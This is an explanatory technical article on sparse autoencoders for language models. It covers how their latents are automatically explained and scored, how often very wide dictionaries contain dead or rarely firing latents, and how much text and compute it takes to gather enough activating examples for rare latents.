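# How well the very rare and dead latents of million-latent sparse autoencoders can be explained

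## Sparse autoencoders and how their latents are explained and scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a short list of active entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called latents (many papers say "features"), and researchers hope each latent corresponds to one thing a person could name, such as a city or a kind of programming error. The largest dictionaries hold tens of millions of latents, too many to read by hand, so a second language model writes a short explanation of each latent and a judge model tests it. Both steps need examples of text on which the latent fires. In very large dictionaries, many latents fire so rarely that ten million tokens of text yield only a handful of examples or none, and how well these latents can be explained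 is still partly an open question.

### Why neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers that its layers update in turn. These numbers are the model's activations, and a neuron is one position in such a list. One way to interpret a model is to explain each neuron separately. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write and then score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and far smaller model. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and that only about one neuron in 300 got an explanation that accounted for most of its strongest activity.

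Many neurons are hard to explain in a short sentence because they are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated things. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore give each of far more than *d* concepts its own direction, though the concepts then interfere with one another somewhat. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that this interference cancels the benefit unless the concepts occur rarely. Rare concepts are thus the natural candidates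 for superposition, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data that Bricken and colleagues used. When they searched the top twenty examples for every neuron in their model, they found only one Arabic text. Their sparse autoencoder still found a latent for Arabic. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly.

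They had first tried to train models without superposition, but gave up because training favours neurons that fire for several features even where superposition is impossible. For example, a model might have one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

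### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Researchers therefore leave the language model as it is and look for the hidden directions afterwards. Let *x* be the activation vector for one token, with *d* numbers, and let *n* be the width of the dictionary, the total number of latents in it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard design as an encoder and a decoder:

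$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder matrix has one row per latent. For each latent, the encoder takes the dot product of *x* with that row, adds a bias, and applies the ReLU function, which sets negative results to zero. The output *z* is a list of *n* activations, one per latent, and latent *i* fires on the token when its activation is above zero. The decoder matrix has one column per latent, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The reconstruction is the sum of the firing latents' columns, each multiplied by its latent's activation.

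Since *n* is usually much larger than *d*, the network could rebuild *x* almost perfectly with thousands of latents active at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. Something has to force sparsity. The older method adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The second term is the sum of all activations multiplied by a constant λ. Its purpose is to limit the *number* of active latents, but a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient for training, so the sum is used instead. The sum pulls every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. The network can also lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each activation in the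 penalty by the length of its decoder column.

The other method, TopK, drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. Gao and colleagues found that TopK rebuilds activations better than the ReLU design at the same sparsity, and that its lead grows with the width of the dictionary. One consequence matters for rare latents. Under ReLU a latent fires whenever its own value is positive, while under TopK it fires only if it also ranks among the top *k* on that token.

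L0 is the average number of latents active on one token (with TopK, it is *k*). A latent's firing frequency is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. The firing frequencies of all latents add up to L0, so the average firing frequency is L0 divided by the width, and it falls as dictionaries widen unless L0 rises proportionally. In the three dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, L0 was below 300. At a width of about 1 million, the average latent therefore fires on fewer than one token in 3,500. At 34 million, it fires on fewer than one in 110,000, or fewer than 90 times in a sample of ten million tokens. About 65% of the latents in that dictionary never fired in such a sample, and excluding them raises the average only to about one token in 40,000.

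### From thousands of latents to millions

The first dictionaries were small. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and did most of their analysis on the one with 4,096. Within eight months, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had trained dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized production model at the time, and OpenAI had trained one of 16 million on GPT-4.

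Researchers widened dictionaries partly to improve reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that at a fixed *k*, a larger language model needs a wider dictionary to reach the same error. Even their autoencoder with 16 million latents had substantial error. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

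The stronger motive for widening dictionaries was to cover more concepts. Widening can split a broad latent into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" latent in a dictionary of 1 million latents, two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. Widening can also add latents for concepts that had none in the smaller dictionary, such as a group of earthquake latents that appeared at 4 million. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even in the widest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

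Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often the concept occurred. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the researchers compared each name's frequency in a stand-in for the training text with the presence of a matching latent. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents, those that fired at least once in the ten-million-token sample. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. Even without a latent for New York City, the model may express it through latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". If the relationship between frequency and dictionary size holds generally, most of the concepts gained by widening a dictionary are rare ones.

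Training data has not grown as fast as the number of latents. Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of sparse autoencoders, includes a series for the model Gemma 2 2B that runs from 16,000 latents to 1 million. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the narrowest was trained on 4 billion tokens and the widest on 16 billion. The widest therefore had 64 times as many latents but only four times as much text, which is on average a sixteenth as much text per latent.

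### Explaining one latent

Bills and colleagues devised the explain-and-score procedure for neurons, and Cunningham and colleagues were among the first to apply it to latents. The most widely used version today comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025). An invented latent can illustrate how it works. This latent is number 70,412 in a dictionary of 131,072, and it fires on the word "draft" when the word means cold air moving through a room.

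First the researcher runs ten million tokens of ordinary web text through the language model in 256-token passages, encodes the activations at every token, and records where latent 70,412 fires and how strongly. Suppose it fires 600 times. The researcher picks 40 activating examples, each a 32-token snippet, marks the tokens on which the latent fires, and lists the strengths after each snippet. The researcher then asks an explainer model (Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta) to describe concisely what the snippets have in common. It returns "the word 'draft' when it refers to cold air in a building". Finally, the judge receives this explanation and 200 texts that were not shown to the explainer, 100 on which the latent fires and 100 on which it does not. The activating texts include ten from each tenth of the latent's range, so that weak firings count as much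 as strong ones.

An explanation's score depends on which 40 examples the explainer is given. One latent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B fires most strongly on "buffer" and more weakly on "buff" and "Buffy". Given only the strongest examples, the explainer produced an explanation about buffers that scored 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole range, it included the other words too, and the score rose to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest examples worked better. They were clearly about food and leftovers and led to a score of 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. On average, sampling from the whole range scored slightly higher.

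### Scoring the explanation

An explanation score measures how well the sentence lets a judge predict the latent's behaviour on new text. Four scores recur in the literature.

In simulation, the judge reads the explanation and predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token of a text. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, so random guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect prediction scores 1.

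In detection, the judge sees whole texts with nothing marked and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. The score is the judge's accuracy, and random guessing would score 0.5.

In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge decides whether the latent fires on them. The score is again the judge's accuracy, and chance is 0.5.

Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and every text into vectors, then ranks the texts by their similarity to the explanation, so it needs no verdicts. The score is the probability that a random activating text ranks above a random non-activating one. Chance level is 0.5.

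Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes out the two main measures. With *a* for the true activation of token *t* in text *s* and *â* for the predicted one, simulation pools all tokens of all texts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

For detection and fuzzing the measure is balanced accuracy, which keeps chance at one half even when the two groups of texts differ in size:

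$$BA = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of activating texts accepted} + \text{share of non-activating texts rejected}\big)$$

Not every paper follows this. For instance, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports detection and fuzzing scores as areas under a curve, so a score of 0.7 there measures something different from a 0.7 elsewhere.

Paulo and colleagues also measured the scores of random explanations. The medians below are for the 131,072-latent autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. The costs are for scoring 100 texts per latent, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge for every method except embedding.

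| Score | Chance | Random explanation | Explanation by Llama 3.1 70B | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | −0.02 | 0.29 | $3,600 |
| Detection | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.74 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.76 | $676 |
| Embedding | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.67 | about $50 |

Detection and fuzzing have largely displaced simulation for big dictionaries, mainly because they cost less to run. Detection is still routinely used. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), for example, uses the version in SAEBench, a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Detection and fuzzing scores also agree fairly well with human grades. When Paulo and colleagues asked human raters to grade explanations, the rank correlation with the raters' grades was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.32 for embedding.

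The same explanation can get very different scores on fuzzing and detection. For one latent, the explainer wrote that it fires on linking verbs, such as "is", that add information about a subject, often in formal or descriptive prose. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised the marked verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because nearly any text contains such a verb. EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, notes that an explanation can also be too broad or too narrow. "The word 'draft'" would cover every firing of latent 70,412 (high recall) but also include drafts of letters (low precision), while "cold air from a window" would exclude those letters but miss some of the firings (high precision, low recall). Random non-activating texts seldom contain the word "draft", so testing on them hardly lowers the score of the explanation that is too broad.

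A score well above chance does not prove that the dictionary has captured something real in the model, or even that the judge used the explanation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze core parts of their autoencoders at random values and got explanation scores comparable to those of fully trained ones. Chen examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, and found that the test code put more marks on non-activating texts than on activating ones, 3.6 against 1.9 on average. A rule that only counted marks, given the number on the non-activating texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language-model judges reached 0.838. Chen did not find that the flaw changes how latents rank against each other, but it makes the absolute score a poor measure of how good an explanation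 is.

These methods need a latent to fire often enough to fill the test, and many latents in a dictionary of millions may not. How many have no examples, or too few to use? Cunningham and colleagues skipped any latent with fewer than 20 usable fragments, and when van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples, the number of latents they could score on one model fell by 51%. Can the remaining rare latents be scored fairly when the same few dozen snippets must be used both to write the explanation and to test it? And are rare latents explained better or worse than common ones? A narrow concept may be easy to describe in a sentence, but the explainer has less evidence for identifying it.

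## Counting dead and ultra-rare latents

Researchers find latents with no examples by counting how often each latent fires in a sample of text. A latent that never fires is dead in that sample. In a sample of ten million tokens, a latent is rare if it fires fewer than 200 times (less than about once per 50,000 tokens) and ultra-rare if it fires fewer than 10 times (less than about once per million tokens).

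Ten million tokens is a common sample size, but some researchers use others. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, called a latent inactive if it did not fire once in 100,000 tokens. They trained dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents for Llama 3.1 8B and considered an inactive share of about 10% satisfactory. Their inactive latents include very rare ones as well as training failures. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, treats every latent that never fires in its evaluation set as wasted capacity.

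The number of dead latents also depends on the rule that decides when a latent fires. In Llama Scope, He and colleagues trained with TopK and then replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold. A latent that never ranks in the top k is dead under TopK but may still exceed the threshold and count as alive.

### Dead shares from 1 million to 34 million latents

The best-known counts date from 2024. In all four dictionaries below, a dead latent is one that did not fire in ten million tokens.

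| Dictionary | Language model | Width | Dead | Alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | about 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

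The first three rows alone suggest that wide dictionaries mostly fill up with dead latents. From the second row to the third, width grew eightfold but the number of alive latents grew only about fourfold. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce the number of dead latents, and Gao and colleagues soon showed that it could. Their dictionary was half as wide as the largest Claude dictionary but had more alive latents.

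Gao and colleagues also trained 2-million-latent dictionaries on GPT-2 without their countermeasures, and up to 90% of the latents died. That is a larger share than in the 34-million-latent dictionary, which is 17 times as wide.

### How training loses latents and revives them

Latents stay dead because training stops updating them. Only the latents that fire on a token contribute to its reconstruction, so the reconstruction error updates only their weights. A latent that fires on no tokens gets no such updates and may stay dead for the rest of training.

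Gao and colleagues' first countermeasure was to initialize the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix, up to a scaling factor. They drew a random unit-length direction for each latent's decoder column and pointed its encoder row in the same direction. Training could then change the two separately. With this start, a latent fires on activations that point along the direction it adds to the reconstruction, so its first firings tend to reduce the error. If the two directions were unrelated, the latent would add a more or less random vector whenever it fired, and training would tend to suppress it.

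The second countermeasure is an auxiliary loss, which gives silent latents something to learn from. It works in four steps:

1. Flag every latent that has not fired in the last ten million tokens.
2. Compute the error that the main reconstruction leaves, *e* = *x* − *x̂*.
3. Take the flagged latents with the highest encoder values on this token (typically 512 of them) and use only these to build an estimate *ê* of the error.
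4. Add the squared difference between *e* and *ê* to the main loss, with a small weight α, typically 1/32.

The full loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

The second term trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. A latent is no longer flagged as dead once it fires normally. The term increases training compute by only about 10%. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the reduction in dead latents to the two countermeasures together. In runs with one or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally declined.

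The ReLU autoencoders that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2 for comparison also had few dead latents, so TopK is not essential for keeping the number low. They trained these autoencoders with resampling, an older remedy that periodically gives dead latents new weights.

However, a low dead share should be read carefully, because the same ten-million-token window triggers the auxiliary loss and determines which latents count as dead in the published 7%. A latent that revives just enough to fire once in ten million tokens counts as alive, but there is almost nothing to explain about it.

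The auxiliary loss may also disturb latents that fire rarely because their concepts are rare. A concept that occurs once in 50 million tokens would occur about 800 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used to train their largest dictionary. But a latent for that concept would be flagged as dead for about 80% of training, during which the auxiliary loss could train it on unrelated errors. Gao and colleagues therefore describe one firing in ten million tokens as a kind of minimum frequency, though they add that the auxiliary loss's small weight may let some latents fall below it.

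### Whether dead latents increase with width

The share of dead latents does not always grow with dictionary width. The four dictionaries in the table differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but later work gives clearer evidence. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B had 61%, 83% and 78% dead latents at three layers when trained without the auxiliary loss. With that loss, dictionaries four times as wide had close to none. The way the encoder scores latents also mattered. On Gemma 2 2B without the auxiliary loss, the standard encoder left 54 to 69% of latents dead, while a version based on cosine similarity left at most 0.1%.

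The share of dead latents also depends on sparsity. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the text embeddings behind a medical search system, and counts a latent as dead if it fires on neither the training corpus nor the training queries. At a constant width of 9,216, the dead share was 29% with 64 active latents per text, 14% with 128 and 4% with 256. Adding the auxiliary loss reduced the dead share at 64 active latents from 29% to 0.4%.

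The share of dead latents also depends on the activations. With the same autoencoder and auxiliary loss, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attributes this difference to outliers in the activations.

Width still makes latents harder to keep alive. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders with few active latents took much longer to revive their dead ones, especially in wide dictionaries, and some never revived them all, even with the auxiliary loss. Wider dictionaries also train on less text per latent. Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-4 the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the width to the power 0.65, so a dictionary ten times as wide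 needs only about 4.5 times as much text, or less than half as much per latent. They point out that this trend must break at some width, since each latent would eventually get almost no training signal. Training their own 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence was too expensive.

### The same dictionary on different text

Even in a fully trained dictionary, the share of dead latents can change by a factor of fifteen depending on the text used. Paulo and colleagues counted how often latents fired in sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, using ten million tokens for each count. They drew the tokens from either RedPajama, a large collection of web text, or the Pile, a mixed collection that they considered closer to the text Google trained these autoencoders on. The figures for 131,000 latents on RedPajama in 256-token passages are averages over layers, and the last column includes latents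 that never fired.

| Width | Text | Passage length | Never fired | Fired at most about 200 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 256 tokens | 15% | 30% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 1,024 tokens | 5% | not given |
| 131,000 | Pile | 256 tokens | 1% | 15% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama | 256 tokens | not given | about 10% |

In the wide dictionary, 15% is about 19,700 latents and 1% is about 1,300, so at least 18,000 of the latents that were silent on RedPajama must have fired on the Pile. They only appeared dead on RedPajama because it didn't have enough of the text that activates them.

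The better-matched corpus removed nearly all the dead latents but hardly reduced the share that fired only rarely. On RedPajama, 15% of latents fired between 1 and 200 times, and on the Pile, 14% did.

Passage length can also affect how many latents appear dead. Google trained these autoencoders on passages of 1,024 tokens, and some latents may respond only to things that need a long passage, such as a reference back to an earlier paragraph. These latents have little chance to fire in passages of 256 tokens. However, ten million tokens make about 39,000 passages of 256 tokens but only about 9,800 of 1,024, so the longer passages may cover fewer separate documents. The dead share still fell from 15% to 5%.

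Paulo and colleagues took the low figure for the 16,000-latent dictionary as a sign that the wider one had learned more latents specific to its training data. The results on the Pile support this, but the comparison of widths is weaker evidence. At a similar L0, latents in a dictionary one-eighth the size fire eight times as often on average, so fewer would fall below 200 firings on any text.

### What zero firings show

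Suppose a latent fires on each token with probability *p*, independently of the other tokens. The probability that it stays silent over *N* tokens is

$$P(\text{silent}) = (1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent that fires on average once in ten million tokens has *pN* = 1 in a sample of ten million tokens, so it has a 37% (*e*⁻¹) chance of looking dead. Two researchers who each draw their own sample of that size have a 47% chance of disagreeing about whether the latent is dead. A latent that fires once in a million tokens, the upper limit for ultra-rare latents, looks dead in only about one such sample in 22,000.

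The same formula gives an upper limit on the frequency of a latent that never fires in a sample. Setting the probability of zero firings to 5% gives *pN* ≈ 3, so zero firings in ten million tokens rule out, with 95% confidence, only frequencies above about 3 in ten million. A latent at that limit would fire about 12,000 times in 40 billion tokens of training text. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would require about three billion tokens with no firings.

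Real firings are not independent, however. A latent for the name of a minor politician may fire twenty times in one article about her and then not at all for millions of tokens. If firings come in bursts of *b* on average, and the bursts are independent, the number of chances to see the latent falls by a factor of *b*:

$$P(\text{silent}) \approx e^{-pN/b}$$

A latent that fires on one token in a million on average, but in bursts of ten, looks dead in 37% of ten-million-token samples, as often as a latent that is ten times rarer and fires independently. Bursts of ten also raise the upper limit on the firing rate of a latent with no observed firings tenfold, from 3 to 30 in ten million tokens. Recording how many separate documents a latent fires in, along with its number of firings, is therefore useful.

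Both formulas also treat *p* as fixed, though it depends on the text. Paulo and colleagues drew samples of equal size from RedPajama and the Pile, so sample size cannot account for the difference between 15% and 1%. Many latents must fire more often on the Pile. Sampling more text from a corpus where the missing latents rarely fire would reveal some of them, but far less efficiently than using text where they fire more often.

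### How often the alive latents fire

Many of the latents that do fire will still have few examples. The average firing frequency of alive latents is L0 divided by their number. In the 34-million-latent dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, this is fewer than 250 firings in ten million tokens, barely above the limit for a rare latent.

Most latents fall below the average, because a few fire extremely often. In the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-2, the densest latent fired on about 40% of tokens, or four million times in ten million tokens. That is as many firings as 16,000 latents with 250 each. Over a sample of 15 million tokens, they found that the logarithm of the firing frequency roughly follows a bell curve. For such a distribution, the average exceeds the median by a factor that depends on the spread σ of the natural logarithm:

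$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of three in frequency, an average of 250 firings means a median of about 140. If it corresponds to a factor of ten, the median is about 18, and roughly 87% of latents fire less often than the average. These spreads are illustrations, since Templeton and colleagues did not publish the spread for their largest dictionary. Even with the smaller spread, more than half of that dictionary's alive latents would be rare.

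Widening a dictionary at a constant *k* lowers the whole distribution of firing frequencies. Gao and colleagues saw the most common frequency fall as the number of latents grew, and He and colleagues saw the same shift between their dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents, both with 50 active latents per token. Countermeasures against dead latents do not change this, and may even lower the average frequency of the alive latents, because they spread the same number of firings over more latents.

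### Dictionaries released in 2025 and 2026

Newer collections tend to have few dead latents, though not all of their reports give comparable figures. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for Alibaba's Qwen models with up to 128,000 latents per dictionary, uses the auxiliary loss with the same weight of 1/32. The Qwen team calls the number of dead latents negligible in almost all of its dictionaries but gives no percentage or token window. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), which also uses an auxiliary loss, reports that at the recorded checkpoints, at most 3 of the 16,384 latents in any dictionary had been silent for the last ten million activations.

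These results confirm that the auxiliary loss works well for dictionaries of up to about 131,000 latents. They do not show whether it can keep nearly all latents alive in dictionaries of tens of millions, so the 7% reported by Gao and colleagues is still the more relevant figure at that scale.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's newer collection, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained wider dictionaries, with up to 1 million latents, for the Gemma 3 models. They also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. They plotted the distribution of firing frequencies over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 51 million tokens) but did not state what share of latents were dead. Most latents fired at low frequencies. An additional penalty on the most active latents removed all those that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

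We can use the formula for silence to compare these samples on a common scale. We calculated the limits in the table below assuming that firings are independent, so the true limits are higher for latents that fire in bursts.

| Sample | Used by | Frequency at which a latent looks dead 37% of the time | Highest frequency compatible with silence (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | He and colleagues | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
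| 10 million tokens | Templeton and colleagues, Gao and colleagues | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 51 million tokens | McDougall and colleagues | 1 in 51 million | 1 in 17 million |

The 10% that He and colleagues accepted is therefore not a worse result than Gao and colleagues' 7%. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has a 37% chance of appearing inactive in He and colleagues' short sample, but would fire about 100 times in ten million tokens. Many of the latents they counted as inactive may therefore be rare rather than dead. The choice of sample also determines which latents receive an explanation score and are included in the average.

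McDougall and colleagues trained the 1-million-latent dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. Dividing these targets by the width gives averages of about 95, 480 and 1,430 firings per latent in ten million tokens, whatever share of the latents is dead. At the sparsest setting, the average latent is therefore rare even if none are dead, and collecting 200 firings from it would take about 21 million tokens.

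## Gathering enough activating examples for rare latents

The standard evaluation needs 140 activating examples per latent, 40 for writing the explanation and 100 for scoring it. Some of the collected examples will be duplicates, so 200 firings is a reasonable target. When Paulo and colleagues tested the effects of latents on a model's output, they left out any latent that fired on fewer than 200 of ten million tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 50,000 just reaches 200 firings in a sample of that size, and rarer latents need more text.

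### What 200 firings cost

The number of tokens needed is 200 divided by the firing frequency. The times and file sizes below are estimates for a language model with 9 billion parameters and a dictionary of 1 million latents, of which 100 fire on each token.

| Firing frequency | Expected firings in 10 million tokens | Tokens for 200 firings | Time on one GPU | Storage for all firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
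| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 20 million | 21 minutes | 24 GB |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 200 million | 3.5 hours | 240 GB |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 2 billion | 35 hours | 2.4 TB |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 20 billion | 15 days | 24 TB |

Running a language model with 9 billion parameters takes about two operations per parameter, or 18 billion per token. If the model's activations have 3,584 numbers, as in Gemma 2 9B, the encoder adds 2 × 3,584 × 1 million, or about 7 billion operations per token. A data-centre GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second can therefore process about 16,000 tokens per second. Each firing is assumed to take 12 bytes of storage, which hold the latent's number, the position in the text and the strength of the firing.

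One run collects examples for all latents, so even the last row is feasible to compute for a model of this size. Finding enough text may be harder, since 20 billion tokens is more than the 16 billion Google used to train its widest dictionary for Gemma 2 2B.

Storing every firing is wasteful, because common latents account for nearly all of them. The package page *Automated Interpretability* describes how Delphi, EleutherAI's software for this pipeline, saves the strengths, locations and tokens in files split by latent. A researcher with a larger sample can instead keep at most 200 examples per latent, by storing the first 200 firings and then storing the *m*-th firing with probability 200/*m*, replacing a random stored one. This gives a uniform random sample of each latent's firings. With 32 tokens of text per example, a million latents need at most 28 GB, however long the run.

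Later passes can also skip latents that already have enough examples, but only if the dictionary uses a fixed threshold for each latent. Under TopK, whether a rare latent fires depends on the values of all the others, so every pass must run the full encoder.

### Why separate documents matter more than firings

Two hundred firings may contain far fewer than 200 useful examples. If a latent fires in bursts of ten, 200 firings come from about 20 documents, and collecting 200 separate documents takes ten times as much text as the table shows. Web text also contains many copies of the same news story, licence or product description, and fifty examples from copies of one press release show the latent in only one context.

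Repeated contexts can also inflate the score. Suppose a latent fires 30 times, all in three articles about a shipyard strike, and the researcher randomly divides the snippets between explaining and scoring. The explainer writes "reports of a shipyard strike", and the judge correctly accepts the held-out snippets. The latent might actually respond to industrial disputes in general, or to a union official's surname, but the explanation would still score well because snippets from the same articles appear in both sets.

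Activating examples overlap somewhat even for common latents. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, compared pairs of activating examples for the same latent. They found that 18.0% of pairs shared an identical run of at least two tokens ending where the latent fires, and 3.7% shared a run of at least five. Forty explaining and 100 scoring examples form 4,000 pairs, so at that rate about 150 would share a run of five or more tokens. These pairs are probably concentrated in latents that respond to fixed phrases.

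To prevent leakage, a researcher should remove copies and near-copies and keep one snippet per document before assigning each document to either explaining or scoring. The check for near-copies should compare the surrounding text, not just the words at the firing token, because a latent for a fixed phrase will fire on identical words in unrelated texts.

### How scores change with fewer examples

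Paulo and colleagues varied the number of examples they showed the explainer, using more than 500 latents from the 131,072-latent dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. The table gives median scores.

| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Cutting the number of examples from 40 to 10 lowered the median fuzzing score by only 0.03. Scores varied much more between latents. With ten examples, the middle half of scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

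However, these latents all had plenty of examples. Paulo and colleagues scored each one on 100 activating texts and could choose the explainer's ten from a large pool, so the ten were likely to come from different documents and include both strong and weak firings. When a latent has only five firings, there is no such choice, and all five may come from one article or be unusually weak. The experiment suggests that ten varied examples are often enough to write an explanation, but it does not show what happens when only five exist.

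### Finding more natural text

The easiest remedy is often to switch to text that resembles the dictionary's training data. When Paulo and colleagues switched from RedPajama to the Pile, most of the silent latents activated, but the number of rare latents stayed about the same. Explanations were no worse, with median detection scores of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile. These explanations describe how latents behave on text like the training data, which may differ from how they behave in, say, conversations with users.

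Longer passages also activate some latents, but the explainer needs to see the relevant part of the passage. Paulo and colleagues show it only 32 tokens per example. They expect this to work badly for latents that depend on longer contexts, and note that longer examples would require either showing fewer of them or using a stronger, more expensive explainer.

Shortening activating examples could stop many latents in wide dictionaries from firing. Tian and colleagues cut each example down to the firing token and ten tokens on either side, then kept only latents that still fired on at least 90% of their shortened examples. In Gemma Scope dictionaries of 65,000 latents, 51% failed this test. At a width of 1 million, 79% failed, leaving about 485 of 2,278 latents. Running each snippet through the model again is a useful check before giving it to an explainer. Discarding the latents that fail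 makes the evaluation cleaner but favours those that respond to nearby words.

Researchers can also save examples while training the sparse autoencoder, since training already processes billions of tokens. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens would fire about 200 times in the last 2 billion tokens of a run. The training program has to record where each activation came from, because it usually shuffles activations from many documents. Latents also change during training, so researchers should run the saved texts through the finished autoencoder and drop those that no longer activate the latent. Scores on the remaining texts could still be biased, because the latent may have adapted to their peculiarities. It is safer to score explanations on text from outside the training run.

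### Searching for likely texts

A researcher who has a few examples can use them to search for similar texts, by keyword or by comparing embeddings. If the selected text makes up a fraction *r* of the corpus and contains a fraction *c* of the latent's firings, the latent fires *c*/*r* times as often there as in the whole corpus. For example, if a latent fires once in ten million tokens, and a search selects 1% of the corpus and captures half of the latent's firings, the latent is 50 times as frequent in the selected text, and 40 million selected tokens yield 200 firings. Search reduces the amount of text that the language model has to process, but the corpus still has to contain 4 billion tokens.

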